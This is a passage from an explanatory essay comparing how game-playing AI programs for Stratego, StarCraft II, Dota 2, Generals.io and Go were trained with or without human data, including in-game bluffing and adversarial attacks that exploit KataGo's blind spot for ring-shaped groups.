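Here π(a) is the probability that the player chooses move a, and ρ(b) is the probability that the opponent chooses move b. The terms marked "ref" are the probabilities under a reference strategy, and η sets the strength of the effect. A player therefore loses reward for straying from the reference and gains reward when the opponent strays. With this change, the two sides' strategies settle instead of cycling. The strategies they settle on become the new reference, and the process repeats.

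Matching pennies illustrates the method. Two players each show a coin, and one wins if the coins match, the other if they differ. At equilibrium both show heads half the time. Perolat and colleagues started both players from a reference of 99.9% heads with η at 0.2, and the players settled on showing heads 89.6% and 26.3% of the time. A second round of the same calculation brings them to about 47% and 39%, and a third to about 48% and 50%.

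In April 2022 DeepNash played for two weeks on Gravon, an online games site. It won 42 of 50 ranked games and reached third place in both that year's ranking and the all-time ranking, which goes back to 2002. Sokota and colleagues argue that this overstates its strength. They report that most serious players had left Gravon by then, so the opponents were far from the best. Those opponents also didn't know that they were facing a program, or that its strategy was fixed, so they could safely use the same trick twice. Sokota and colleagues built the rival program, but results from the 2023 Stratego World Championship support their argument. DeepNash won 19 demonstration games there and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players who tried it won.

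DeepNash did bluff. In one Gravon game, it chased an 8 with an unidentified Scout, as if the Scout were the Marshal. The human player led the Scout towards a Spy, attacked with the Spy, and lost the Spy. In another game, DeepNash moved its real Marshal in a way that the opponent apparently took for a bluff, and the opponent attacked it with an 8. DeepNash also hid its strong pieces. When it could have captured a 6 with its 9, it gave that move zero probability, probably because the capture would have revealed the 9. Perolat and colleagues say they use words such as "deception" for convenience, to describe the play as a human observer might. Training rewarded DeepNash only for winning.

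These bluffs are slightly relevant to manipulation as well as to skill in contests, because DeepNash led experienced players to false conclusions without using human data. But any careful player might draw the same conclusions, since an unknown piece that chases an 8 may well be the Marshal. DeepNash did not need to know whom people trust or which stories they find convincing, and it could not have used such knowledge in Stratego.

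People did influence DeepNash in another way. From June 2021, Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion and co-author of the paper, helped evaluate successive versions and find their weaknesses, which the developers then worked on. This falls in the grey area where human results guide a program's design without entering its training.

### How Ataraxos learned

A small group of academics at four American universities built Ataraxos, a program with three neural networks. They posted the work in November 2025, and *Nature* published it in 2026.

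The setup network places the 40 pieces one square at a time, choosing each piece based on those already placed. The move network takes a description of the position and returns a probability for every legal move, along with a prediction of the game's result. In training, the setup network supplies the starting positions, the move network plays both sides, and the results are used to update both networks. When Sokota and colleagues replaced the learned setups with random ones, the program improved much less. Random setups are weak, and training on them also led the move network to misjudge what its opponents' pieces were likely to be.

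Ataraxos also needed a way to avoid cycling, and its method is to pull play towards randomness by an amount that shrinks during training. In simplified form, the move network tries to maximise

average result − α × distance from random play,

where α is large at first and falls. Rock-paper-scissors shows why α matters. Take again the opponent who throws rock 40% of the time, against whom paper gains 0.1 a round, rock gains nothing and scissors loses 0.1. If the distance is the standard one, in which the best reply makes each throw proportional to exp(gain/α), then at α = 1 the reply throws paper only 37% of the time. At α = 0.01 it throws paper almost every time, and the cycling starts again.

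Sokota and colleagues therefore matched the size of each change in the program's play to the strength of the pull. The pull is strong early in training, so the program can safely make large changes and improve fast. As the pull weakens, the changes get smaller. When they reduced the randomness too slowly, the program stayed underdeveloped. When they reduced it too fast, the program improved quickly but then lost the ability to learn more and often became easy to exploit.

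The belief network was trained last, on games that the other two networks played against each other after they had finished training. It learned to predict the types of the opponent's hidden pieces from what one player could see. Its predictions were easy to check because the full state of a self-play game is recorded.

During a match Ataraxos uses the move and belief networks to search before each move:

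1. The belief network proposes many possible versions of the opponent's hidden army, with the likelier ones appearing more often.
2. For each move under consideration, the move network plays the game forward from these versions, taking both sides, for up to 40 turns.
3. The program averages the predicted results for each move, adjusts the probabilities from the move network towards the moves that did well, and picks a move at random according to the adjusted probabilities.

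The search took about 1.3 seconds a move. Each setup came straight from the setup network, with a new one for each game.

The main training run took a week on 16 graphics processors and used 163 million finished games, about a thirtieth as many as DeepNash needed. Sokota and colleagues estimate that the whole project, including the belief network, cost under $8,000. They estimate that DeepNash cost between $3 million and $4.5 million, based partly on the memory of one of its developers. DeepMind told them that the two programs could not play each other because the DeepNash code no longer worked.

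### The match with Pim Niemeijer

Pim Niemeijer, from the Netherlands, has won four world championships and 15 national ones, and has spent more than 600 weeks as the top-ranked player. He played Ataraxos 20 times over three weeks on Strategus, the main website for competitive Stratego. Sokota and colleagues paid him $1,000 to take part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. They told him that the program would not adapt to his play, so he could try something in one game, keep it if it worked, and take his time preparing for the next. De Boer, the former champion who had helped DeepMind, considered this a large handicap for the program.

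Ataraxos won 15 games, lost 1 and drew 4, so Niemeijer earned $1,300 out of a possible $3,000. Counting draws as half a win, the program scored 85%. Strong Stratego players have to take risks with hidden pieces, so even a much better player loses some games. Max Roelofs, three times runner-up at the world championship, said that margins at the top are very thin. If the two sides were equally strong and the games independent, the chance of Ataraxos winning at least 15 of the 16 decisive games would be 17 in 65,536, or about 0.00026. The games were not really independent, because Niemeijer was changing his approach, but luck is still unlikely to explain the margin.

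AtaraxosAI's online archive, *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, lets anyone replay the games. Players who studied Ataraxos said that its pieces were hard to read and its setups less predictable than a person's. It rarely used some common bluffs and used others that people consider far too risky. When it was behind, it stalled and pestered in ways that some players find rude. Some of its play seemed arrogant to the players who studied it, although in a sense the program had no view of its opponent. A program that had learned from human games would probably have copied human bluffs and manners too.

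In August 2025, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 games against people attending the Stratego World Championship. They varied in strength and had no time to prepare, so the result is better evidence of how well the program copes with many styles than of its limits.

Sokota and colleagues also trained a version for Barrage Stratego, which has eight pieces a side and rewards bluffing and risk more. It played three of the world's four top-ranked people, each a two-time Barrage world champion, in series of 50 games. The belief network was not ready when the series began, so the first three used only the setup and move networks.

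| Opponent and ranking | Search before each move | Wins | Losses | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axel Hangg, 4th | No | 29 | 17 | 4 |
| Sébastien Crot, 3rd | No | 36 | 12 | 2 |
| Pim Niemeijer, 1st | No | 26 | 21 | 3 |
| Pim Niemeijer, 1st | Yes | 31 | 14 | 5 |

The first series against Niemeijer was close enough that a player of his own strength could easily have got the same result. The second was a clearer win, even though he had already played 50 games against the same setups and a similar style.

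### An opponent model that describes the program itself

The belief network is the part of Ataraxos that most resembles a model of human players, because it infers an opponent's hidden pieces from their behaviour. It learned to do this from games in which Ataraxos played both sides, so it estimates what Niemeijer's pieces would be if Ataraxos had made his moves. The move-by-move search also assumes that the opponent plays like Ataraxos. This generic opponent model was good enough to beat the best human player.

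The example of the chased Colonel helps explain why. Suppose Ataraxos plays Red with the balanced strategy, and Blue is a person who never bluffs and chases only with the Marshal. The program's estimate that one chase in three is genuine is badly wrong, because all of them are. Yet the person does no better than a balanced player would. The Marshal appears in one encounter in nine. Red then retreats half the time and fights half the time, and the person gains three points on average, or 1/3 of a point per encounter overall. A balanced player also gains 1/3, because bluffing with Scouts earns nothing extra against this defence.

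The program does lose something by estimating wrongly. A program that knew this person never bluffed would always retreat, and would hold them to 1/9 of a point. But always retreating is risky, because the person could start chasing with every piece and gain a full point each time.

Ataraxos only approximates an equilibrium, so a wrong estimate can cause losses as well as missed winnings. Sokota and colleagues tested this by changing parts of the search, playing each version against other programs, and rating it on the Elo scale used in chess.

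| Version | Elo | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Move network alone, no search | 2095 | 2091–2100 |
| Full search, as used in the match | 2218 | 2177–2266 |
| Search that assumes the opponent set up and moved at random | 2148 | 2108–2188 |
| Search free to depart from the move network at no cost | 1733 | 1701–1761 |

The belief network probably helped, since the program did about 70 points worse with a crude guess in its place, though the ranges overlap. The last row shows the search without its usual penalty for straying from what the move network recommends. The program then played far worse than with no search at all, because the search found moves that worked only against quirks of the move network that real opponents did not have. Sokota and colleagues expected this problem with people in particular. They randomly switched off parts of the belief network during training, a common way to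 make a network less dependent on the details of its examples, so that it would cope better with positions that human players reach and Ataraxos does not.

The Barrage results suggest that the explicit belief network is not essential either. Without it, the program still clearly beat Hangg and Crot. The move network has to choose moves without seeing the hidden pieces, so it must have learned something about what they tend to be, but it learned this from the same self-play games.

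### Human knowledge in Ataraxos and Obscuro

Ataraxos trained only on data from its own games, but its designers built in some knowledge of Stratego by choosing what information it receives. For each piece, the input to the move network includes whether the piece has ever threatened an enemy, run from one, protected another piece, or passed up a chance to attack, all clues that a human player would watch for. The designers also thank three people for help that included playtesting, so some human reactions may have shaped the design, as they did with DeepNash.

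Obscuro, a program for fog-of-war chess, relied on more human knowledge. In this variant, players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. Brian Hu Zhang and Tuomas Sandholm, a co-author of Libratus, presented Obscuro at the ICLR conference in 2026, and it beat the best human players. Its strength comes from search during play, and it judges the positions it reaches with the evaluation function of Stockfish, a leading program for ordinary chess. Stockfish's developers refined that function over many years, so Obscuro starts with a lot of chess knowledge, but very little of it is about how people behave when they can't see the whole board. Sokota and colleagues suggest that ideas from Obscuro's search could make Ataraxos stronger, because Ataraxos's search makes only one round of adjustment per move and soon stops benefiting from extra computing.

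### Studying a program that never changes

Niemeijer never played a version of Ataraxos that had studied his past games. Such a version might have won more games, as in the example of the player who never bluffs. But Ataraxos had already scored 17 of 20 points against him, so it could have gained at most three more. A human model could help more against opponents closer to the program in strength.

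A bigger gap in the evidence is that opponents have had little time to look for weaknesses in Ataraxos. Nobody can calculate exploitability for full Stratego, so the evidence comes from the opponents who have tried to beat it. Niemeijer had three weeks and 20 games, and a person preparing alone can test only a few ideas in that time. The professionals who played Libratus had far more hands to study, and that program fixed weaknesses in its play overnight, which Ataraxos does not do. Ataraxos's code is public, so a determined player could train a copy, spend months looking for a line of play that beats it, and then use that line in every game.

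## StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Generals.io: how much human data real-time strategy needed

Ataraxos beat the best Stratego player after a week of self-play, without any human games. Real-time strategy games are harder to learn this way. Both sides act at once, a few times a second, on a map that each can only partly see, and some games last most of an hour. An agent that starts with random actions almost never defeats its opponent, so self-play gives it very few wins to learn from. Developers have addressed this by supplying human information in different forms and amounts.

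| Agent | Human games used in training | Rewards for things other than winning | Changes to the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar, StarCraft II (2019) | 971,000 | Following a plan taken from a human game | None |
| OpenAI Five, Dota 2 (2019) | Only statistics on which items people buy | Gold, kills, damage to buildings and more | 17 of 117 heroes, some items removed |
| Generals.io agent (2025) | 16,320 | Gaining land, units and castles | None |
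| Generals.io agent (2026) | None | None | None in play, but shorter distances early in training |

### AlphaStar and its league

In StarCraft II, each player gathers resources, builds a base and an army, and tries to destroy all the opponent's buildings. A game lasts about ten minutes, and a player has roughly 10^26 possible choices at each step. DeepMind's AlphaStar was the first program to reach Grandmaster, the highest league of human players, in the full game. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe its training in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*.

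They considered discovering new strategies one of the main difficulties. Their example is an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. Flying units might make it stronger, but it first has to put up the right buildings in the right order and learn to use the new units, and until then every step makes it weaker. Suppose, for illustration, that a strategy takes ten particular choices in a row. An exploring agent that makes each choice with a probability of one in ten will complete the sequence about once in 10 billion attempts. An agent that has copied people and makes each choice half the time will complete it about once in a thousand.

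Human replays entered AlphaStar's training in four places.

- Imitation. Before any self-play, AlphaStar learned to predict each action in 971,000 recorded games by players from the top 22%. It then trained further on 16,000 games won by very strong players.
- A penalty for straying. During the later training, it lost reward whenever its action probabilities differed from those of the imitator.
- Plans to follow. In some games the main agents earned extra reward for copying a plan from a randomly chosen human game. The plan listed the first 20 buildings and units, and everything the player had built by the end.
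- Opponents. The artificial opponents that looked for AlphaStar's weaknesses also began as copies of the imitator, and the trainers reset many of them to that state along the way.

AlphaStar is the best-known example of league training. Its league had 12 learning agents, four for each of the game's three races (Protoss, Terran and Zerg): a main agent, a main exploiter and two league exploiters. The main exploiters played against the main agents to find their flaws, and the league exploiters looked for strategies that no player in the league could beat. Frozen copies of these agents regularly joined the league, which had almost 900 players after 44 days.

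A main agent spent about a third of its games on self-play and half on past players, chosen so that the hardest came up most often. If the agent beats an opponent with probability w, its chance of meeting that opponent is proportional to

(1 − w)^p,

where p sets how strongly the choice favours hard opponents. With p = 2 and three opponents that the agent beats 90%, 50% and 20% of the time, it meets them in 1%, 28% and 71% of these games. It never meets an opponent it always beats. This helped with the cycling problem. Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3 million rock-paper-scissors loops in the league that included at least one exploiter, and only about 200 among the main agents alone.

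The league gave AlphaStar varied opponents, but that variety started from human play, because league training began only with agents that had already learned by imitation (DeepMind, 2019).

Vinyals and colleagues tested AlphaStar under anonymous accounts on Battle.net, StarCraft II's official matchmaking service. To keep the contest fair, they limited AlphaStar to 22 actions in any five seconds and made it move a camera around the map as people do. It earned ratings of 6,275 with Protoss, 6,048 with Terran and 5,835 with Zerg, and ranked above 99.8% of players, which is short of superhuman. The researchers checked their rating method on their co-author Dario Wünsch, a professional player, and his rating came out at 6,334. Opponents did not know they were facing AlphaStar and met it too rarely to study it.

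Vinyals and colleagues trained versions of AlphaStar with less human data to find out what the data contributed. To save compute, they used one map, one match-up (Protoss against Protoss), no exploiters and 10 billion training steps. The ratings are on an Elo scale where a bot that never acts scores zero.

| Version | Elo |
|---|---|
| Imitation, penalty for straying, and human plans | 1540 |
| Imitation and penalty for straying | 1400 |
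| Imitation, then free training | 1020 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| *The game's own Elite bot* | *603* |
| *The game's own Very Easy bot* | *418* |
| No human data | 149 |

The version without human data rated below the bot that the game labels Very Easy, so its problem was with the basics of StarCraft rather than with human play in particular. A good start was also not enough, since unconstrained training after imitation added only 84 points, while the penalty that kept the agent close to human play added another 380. Adding both types of exploiter raised the main agent's rating from 1,540 to 1,824, a gain of 284 points, compared with 1,391 for all the uses of human data together.

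This test does not prove that human data is indispensable in StarCraft, because more training might have closed the gap. The opponents used for the ratings were also derived largely from human play, which favored agents that knew human strategies, though that can hardly explain a rating below Very Easy. But AlphaStar is not evidence that a league of diverse artificial opponents is enough by itself, because its league started from agents trained on human games.

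*Two-Bridge* (2026), a recent StarCraft II benchmark, trains its agents from scratch, with no demonstrations, scripts or curriculum. The agents play short scenarios that combine moving to a goal with fighting. Each trained on consumer hardware for 10 million steps, a thousandth as many as in AlphaStar's test. Most did badly, and they made clear progress only when the navigation goal was close by. This leaves open whether far more self-play could replace replays in the full game.

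### OpenAI Five

In Dota 2, two teams of five try to destroy a structure called the ancient in each other's base. Each player controls one hero and gathers gold to make it stronger. A game takes about 45 minutes. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which used five copies of one neural network, each controlling a hero. It trained by self-play, with 80% of games against the current version and 20% against older ones. OpenAI (2019) put the total at about 45,000 years of play over ten months.

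Berner and colleagues describe this as training without any human gameplay data, with one exception noted in a footnote. A script chose which items each hero bought. To vary the purchases during training, the designers added random items, drawn according to how often people buy them for that hero.

OpenAI Five depended much more on what its designers knew about the game. They wrote the reward function at the start of the project from their own familiarity with Dota. A hero gained 0.006 points for each unit of gold, lost 1 point for dying, and gained 5 if its team won. Before adjustments for the stage of the game and the other team's earnings, collecting 1,000 gold therefore earned a hero 6 points, more than winning did. Scripts also controlled the courier that delivers items and decided the order in which heroes improved their abilities. This is knowledge about the game, like the value of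 a rook in chess, and not about the players.

The hand-made rewards may not have been essential. In a small-scale test, Berner and colleagues trained a version whose reward depended only on winning or losing. It learned much more slowly but eventually beat a scripted bot consistently. Its skill rating reached 155, compared with 0 for random play, about 105 for the scripted bot and 254 for the version that beat the world champions.

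OpenAI Five's results against people come from a restricted version of Dota 2. It could play 17 of the 117 heroes, and its designers removed items that let a player control several units at once. They had tried to extend the pool to 25 heroes. Its play with the added heroes reached about the 95th percentile of human players, but was not improving fast enough to reach professional level in time for the championship match.

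In August 2018, OpenAI Five won one of three games against Team Secret, then lost both of its games against professionals at The International, Dota's main annual tournament. The Wire reported that its heroes tended to stay together even when they should have spread out, and that the human teams exploited this. Between October and February it won all ten of its games against three professional teams, and in April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. An equally good team would win both games a quarter of the time, so the OG match alone is weak evidence, but the ten earlier wins make luck an unlikely explanation. OpenAI attributed the improvement to eight times as much training compute.

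OpenAI then opened the program to the public for four days. It won 99.4% of its 7,257 games against 3,193 teams. Human players abandoned 3,140 of the games it won, but it still won 99.0% of the rest. Twenty-nine teams beat it a total of 42 times. According to GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*, the first human win took 459 games, and one team won ten.

In Vice's *We Will Win*, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman described how people won. They built up resources slowly, attacked the weak points left by the scripted parts, and never gave the program a fair fight. Players shared their findings online, including that the program struggled with attacks from several directions at once. The Swedish player Niklas Högström expected people to come out ahead of the program because, he said, "They are not learning, but we humans are."

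Brockman told GamesBeat that no one had found the kind of easy exploit that defeats hand-written bots, but players had only four days to look. People have had years to study self-taught Go programs and have found ways to beat them.

### Generals.io before and after

Generals.io is a browser game with simple rules, so it takes much less compute to simulate than StarCraft or Dota. Two players each start with a single base, called a general, on a grid of up to 23 by 23 cells. Each general produces a unit every other turn, and every 50 turns each cell a player owns produces one more. Both players move at the same time, twice a second, and the first to capture the other's general wins. They see only their own cells and the ones next to them, plus a scoreboard with each side's total land and army.

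In *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, Straka and Schmid (2025) selected 16,320 games with at least one strong player from 347,000 recorded Generals.io games. After three hours of learning to predict the players' moves, their agent could beat mediocre opponents. Self-play made the agent stronger, but it settled into gathering an army and attacking, which experienced players could fend off. To correct this, Straka and Schmid rewarded the agent during the game as well as at the end.

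They used a method called potential-based reward shaping. The designer writes a function φ that scores a position by how far ahead the agent is, here in land, units and castles. Each move then earns the change in that score:

extra reward = φ(new position) − φ(old position).

Over a whole game these changes cancel, apart from the first and last scores. If φ is zero when the game ends, the agent's total is

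result of the game − φ(starting position).

Nothing the agent does can change the starting position, so the best strategy without shaping is still the best with it. The extra rewards only give the agent earlier feedback on whether it is doing well. Straka's (2026) project walkthrough, *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning*, adds that this guarantee is weaker in practice because training stops long before the agent reaches the best strategy. Agents trained with different versions of φ ended up with visibly different styles.

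Straka and Schmid also had each new version play against a pool of its three most recent predecessors. The finished agent ranked among the top 25 players on the game's public ladder and won about 10% of its games against the top five.

A year later Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, dropped all three aids. Their agent started from random play, received a reward only for winning or losing, and always played against its current self. They took part of their training method from Ataraxos. The version that played people used network weights averaged over roughly the last thousand rounds of training, and each round trained only on the quarter of moves whose results differed most from the network's predictions.

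The Generals.io agent's training kept one piece of human design, a curriculum. A player moving at random on a full-size map rarely finds the opposing general, so the first games placed the generals two to six cells apart. As the agent learned to beat an opponent that moved at random, the distance grew in stages to between 17 and 28 cells.

The agent played on the ladder from April to June 2026 and ranked first in all ten weekly standings for that period. It won 82.5% of 1,147 rated games. The table gives its results against people. The last two rows cover the two highest-rated humans, and their totals include 15 games played after June.

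| Opponents | Games | Agent won | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated below 80 | 346 | 306 | 88.4% |
| Rated 80–89 | 235 | 198 | 84.3% |
| Rated 90–99 | 330 | 263 | 79.7% |
| Rated 100 or more | 158 | 110 | 69.6% |
| Mithraaaa | 256 | 189 | 73.8% |
| shimatetsu | 50 | 32 | 64.0% |

The result against Mithraaaa, whom the game's community regards as its best player ever, is far too strong to be luck. The result against shimatetsu is less certain. The agent won 25 games and lost 17 during the two months, and a player of equal skill would do at least as well about one time in seven. It then won seven of the eight later games.

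It still lost 85 games to these two people. Many of those losses were probably due to chance, because players have to guess where the hidden general is, and even people rated below 80 won about one game in nine. Mithraaaa also played the unchanging program 249 times in two months, which is far more practice than Pim Niemeijer had against Ataraxos. Someone who had found a reliable way to beat the program would have started to win most games, but Mithraaaa won only two of the next seven.

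The agent had also learned a generic opponent model. Straka and colleagues found one component of the network whose attention followed the probable position of the enemy general. After the two sides had met but before the agent had seen the general, this component identified the correct three-by-three block of cells on 32% of turns and came within one block on 79%. Random guesses would score 1.6% and 12%. These figures come from self-play, so the component, like Ataraxos's belief network, may be less accurate against people.

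The comparison between the two agents doesn't isolate the effect of human data, because so much else changed. The 2025 agent trained for 39 hours on one graphics processor, and the 2026 agent for seven days on four, about 17 times as many processor-hours. The new simulator also ran on the graphics processor itself, at over 40 million turns a second, compared with about 3,500 for the old one. Straka's walkthrough gives the first agent's experience as 142.56 million samples and the second's as 260 billion steps. The training settings that Straka and colleagues list imply only about 40 billion turns for the second agent, which is still at least 280 times the first agent's experience. The second agent also had a different type of network. Straka and colleagues did not train a version of it that started from human games, so it is unknown whether replays would have made it stronger or only quicker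 to train.

Straka and colleagues did run a controlled test of reward shaping, using four pairs of runs that differed only in whether they had it. The shaped runs led by an average of 150 Elo points after 24 hours and 90 after 48 hours. By then the lead had disappeared in two pairs but was still large in the other two. The final agent had roughly ten times as much experience as these runs. Straka and colleagues expect the advantage to shrink further at that scale, but they did not test this.

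### Knowledge of people or a shortcut

A program can learn about both a game and its players from recorded games, and Vinyals and colleagues wanted AlphaStar to learn both. They used replays to solve the exploration problem and "to encourage robust behaviour against likely human play". Their imitator was a model of how people play, but AlphaStar mostly used it to choose its own actions, and the only human-like play it faced came from opponents that had started from the same imitator.

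There is much better evidence that replays helped with exploration. Self-play agents in two of these games settled early on a crude strategy. OpenAI Five's heroes moved around as a group of five and fought whoever they met, which earned rewards quickly but gave up the gold elsewhere on the map. Its designers responded by assigning heroes to areas and taking points away when they left, although this made little difference in a later test. The 2025 Generals.io agent started by imitating strong players but still began attacking constantly, and shaped rewards corrected this. The 2026 agent became far stronger without imitation or shaped rewards, after at least 280 times as much play. Human games and hand-made rewards both lead an agent towards strategies that a short run of self-play would miss, but a long enough run can find some of them without help.

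Replays could still add something that more self-play does not. Straka and Schmid played four versions of their 2025 agent against one another: one that only imitated human replays, and three that added self-play, then shaped rewards, then the pool of past opponents. Each version beat the one before it about 70% of the time, but the last two both won 73.6% of their games against the imitator. Training against the pool made the agent better at beating the previous version without making it better at beating the imitator. This is only a hint, because the imitator is a poor substitute for a person. Even a mediocre player changes habits after a few losses. A direct test would train two agents with the same amount of computation, one with replays and one without, and compare them against people.

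For claim A, the results suggest that how much an agent loses by excluding human data depends on the game. In StarCraft II, AlphaStar lost almost all of its strength without human data at the budget that Vinyals and colleagues tested. In Generals.io, an agent trained without human data outplayed the best people, and a model of human play could have gained it at most the 30% or so of games that it lost to the strongest players. The difference is partly due to how much computation practice takes. Generals.io is simple enough to run millions of turns a second on one processor, while OpenAI needed ten months and thousands of processors to outplay the best people at a restricted version of Dota 2. Berner and colleagues expect their methods to work for any two-sided contest with strictly opposed interests, provided that developers can simulate hundreds of thousands of copies of it at once.

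## Go: self-taught programs and the people who find their weaknesses

DeepMind came closer than the Generals.io researchers to a controlled test of what human games add, because it built strong Go programs both with and without human games. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. Both players see the whole board, so neither can bluff about hidden information.

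### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to predict moves from about 30 million positions in games between strong human players, then improved through self-play. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. According to Plaat's *Learning to Play* (2026), experts had expected this to take at least ten more years.

AlphaGo Zero followed in 2017. It started from random moves and trained without human games. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100–0 against the version that had beaten Lee. That score exaggerates the effect of dropping human games, because Zero also had a better network and a better search. AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison, since it used the same network design and learning method as Zero but started from human games and kept some hand-made features. A larger version of Zero, trained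 for 40 days, beat Master 89–11.

DeepMind's paper on the program, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), also compares two networks of the same design, one trained only on human games and the other only on self-play. The first was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the second became the stronger player within 24 hours of training. This result is strong evidence against claim A for games played on even terms.

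Zero chooses a move by looking ahead. Its network gives each legal move a probability and estimates who will win from any position. The search then explores one line of play after another, and at each position it follows the move a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a)).

Q(a) is the average result the network has predicted after move a, and P(a) is the probability it first gave to the move. N is the number of times the search has visited this position, N(a) is the number of those visits that followed move a, and c is a constant. The search begins with moves to which the network first gave a high probability and shifts towards those with better predicted results. It applies the same rule to both sides, so it assumes an opponent who plays as well as the program does.

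### The cyclic attack

KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download, learns mainly by self-play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, called an adversary, solely to beat KataGo.

The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When its search reached a position where KataGo was to move, it used KataGo's network, rather than its own, to predict the reply. This gave it an almost exact model of one particular opponent. Wang and colleagues first trained it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved it on to stronger ones as it began to win.

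The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. This worked only when KataGo searched little or not at all, and a simple rule about when to pass stopped it completely. Wang and colleagues then attacked the repaired program and found a more serious flaw. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large group of stones in a ring, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

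Training this adversary took 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions a move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any person. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined 10 million positions a move, which takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer. Despite these wins, the adversary loses to amateurs.

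Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the paper's authors, learned the method by studying the adversary's games. Without computer help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on an online Go server. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a lead that would let a professional beat anyone. Other people have since used the method against several more strong programs.

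People had been playing and studying KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had used this weakness before. A program with free access to KataGo's network found it first, and a person could then learn it from game records.

### Attempts at a defence

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the trap was already under way. They added more positions as Go players online found new forms of the ring, so people were now contributing knowledge of the game, though not records of human play. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games, even when KataGo examined only 32 positions a move. Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the repaired network, and it started winning again with a slightly different ring.

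Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* In one, KataGo and an adversary took turns learning to beat each other for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods. KataGo's developer had suggested that this might explain why it misjudges large rings. They trained a new program from scratch with a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The new program won two of three games against professionals, but it could also be beaten with the ring.

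The table shows how often each program lost to an adversary trained against it. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI.

| Program under attack | Positions examined per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, with ring positions in training | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, with more of them | 4,096 | 65% |
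| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with more still | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds against adversaries | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

Tseng and colleagues used different amounts of compute for each attack, so the rows are not a ranking of defences. Every defence made attacks harder without stopping them. KataGo learned to beat each adversary it had faced, then lost to the next. The variations in the ring that fooled it are subtle to a human player and hardly change how difficult the ring is to defend. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness in the December 2023 network, which could be made to give away two stones for nothing. An adversary using this weakness won 91% of games, though it did less well when KataGo searched more.

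There seems to be no published attack on a KataGo network newer than May 2024, and no published defence that has held. Whether the networks of late 2026 would lose to a newly trained adversary is unknown.

### Would human games have prevented this?

Excluding human data probably doesn't limit a Go program's ability to outplay people, although nobody has tested this directly by training two otherwise identical programs, one with human games and one without, and attacking both.

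The ring is rare in human play too, because setting it up takes a long series of poor moves that an attentive opponent punishes. A collection of human games would therefore contain only a handful of examples. These would be unlikely to help much, since many thousands of examples in KataGo's own training did not teach it to handle new versions. People avoid the trap because they can work out from the rules whether a surrounded group has any empty points left, and even a novice can learn the defence from a short explanation. Written explanations of Go might therefore help a program more than records of play.

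Tseng and colleagues mention two other projects that trained Go networks on a mixture of human games and games by earlier programs. A partly transformer-based network from one project resisted a set of ring positions better than an ordinary network of similar size, but was still vulnerable. This is weak evidence about the effect of human data, because the comparison was between network designs, not kinds of data.

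With network type largely ruled out, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself. An opponent that is always equally strong and judges positions the same way never tests the mistakes it shares with the program. The researchers suggest training against a varied population of opponents, as in AlphaStar's league, or using the method behind DeepNash. Human games would add some variety, but so would artificial opponents, one of which produced the ring attack.

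The attack shows that a program can be far better than people on average without being close to an equilibrium strategy. Pelrine won because he knew about a weakness in KataGo, so the attack does not show that a lack of information about people hurt KataGo.

### Shin Jin-seo's handicap match

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the top-ranked player in the world, beat KataGo by two games to one, starting each game with an advantage of two extra stones on the board. PC Gamer's headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, omits this important condition.

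The other conditions also favoured him. *'인간이 AI 이겼다' 신진서, 카타고에 역전 우승…공식 2점 접바둑 첫 2연승* (이, 2026) reports that Shin had five hours a game, plus a final allowance of 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. KataGo ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards. It also had to stop computing while Shin was thinking, according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report on the second game.

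Shin lost the first game after KataGo surprised him in the opening. He then tried to protect his lead, which was about 17 points according to the Chinese report. In the second game he chose a long, well-studied opening sequence that settled a large area early and left KataGo less room to catch up. He came under heavy pressure in the middle game and thought for a time that he was losing, but won by 4.5 points. In the third he avoided fights, built territory and won by 11.5 points, and the AI estimate of his chances stayed at 99% or more throughout.

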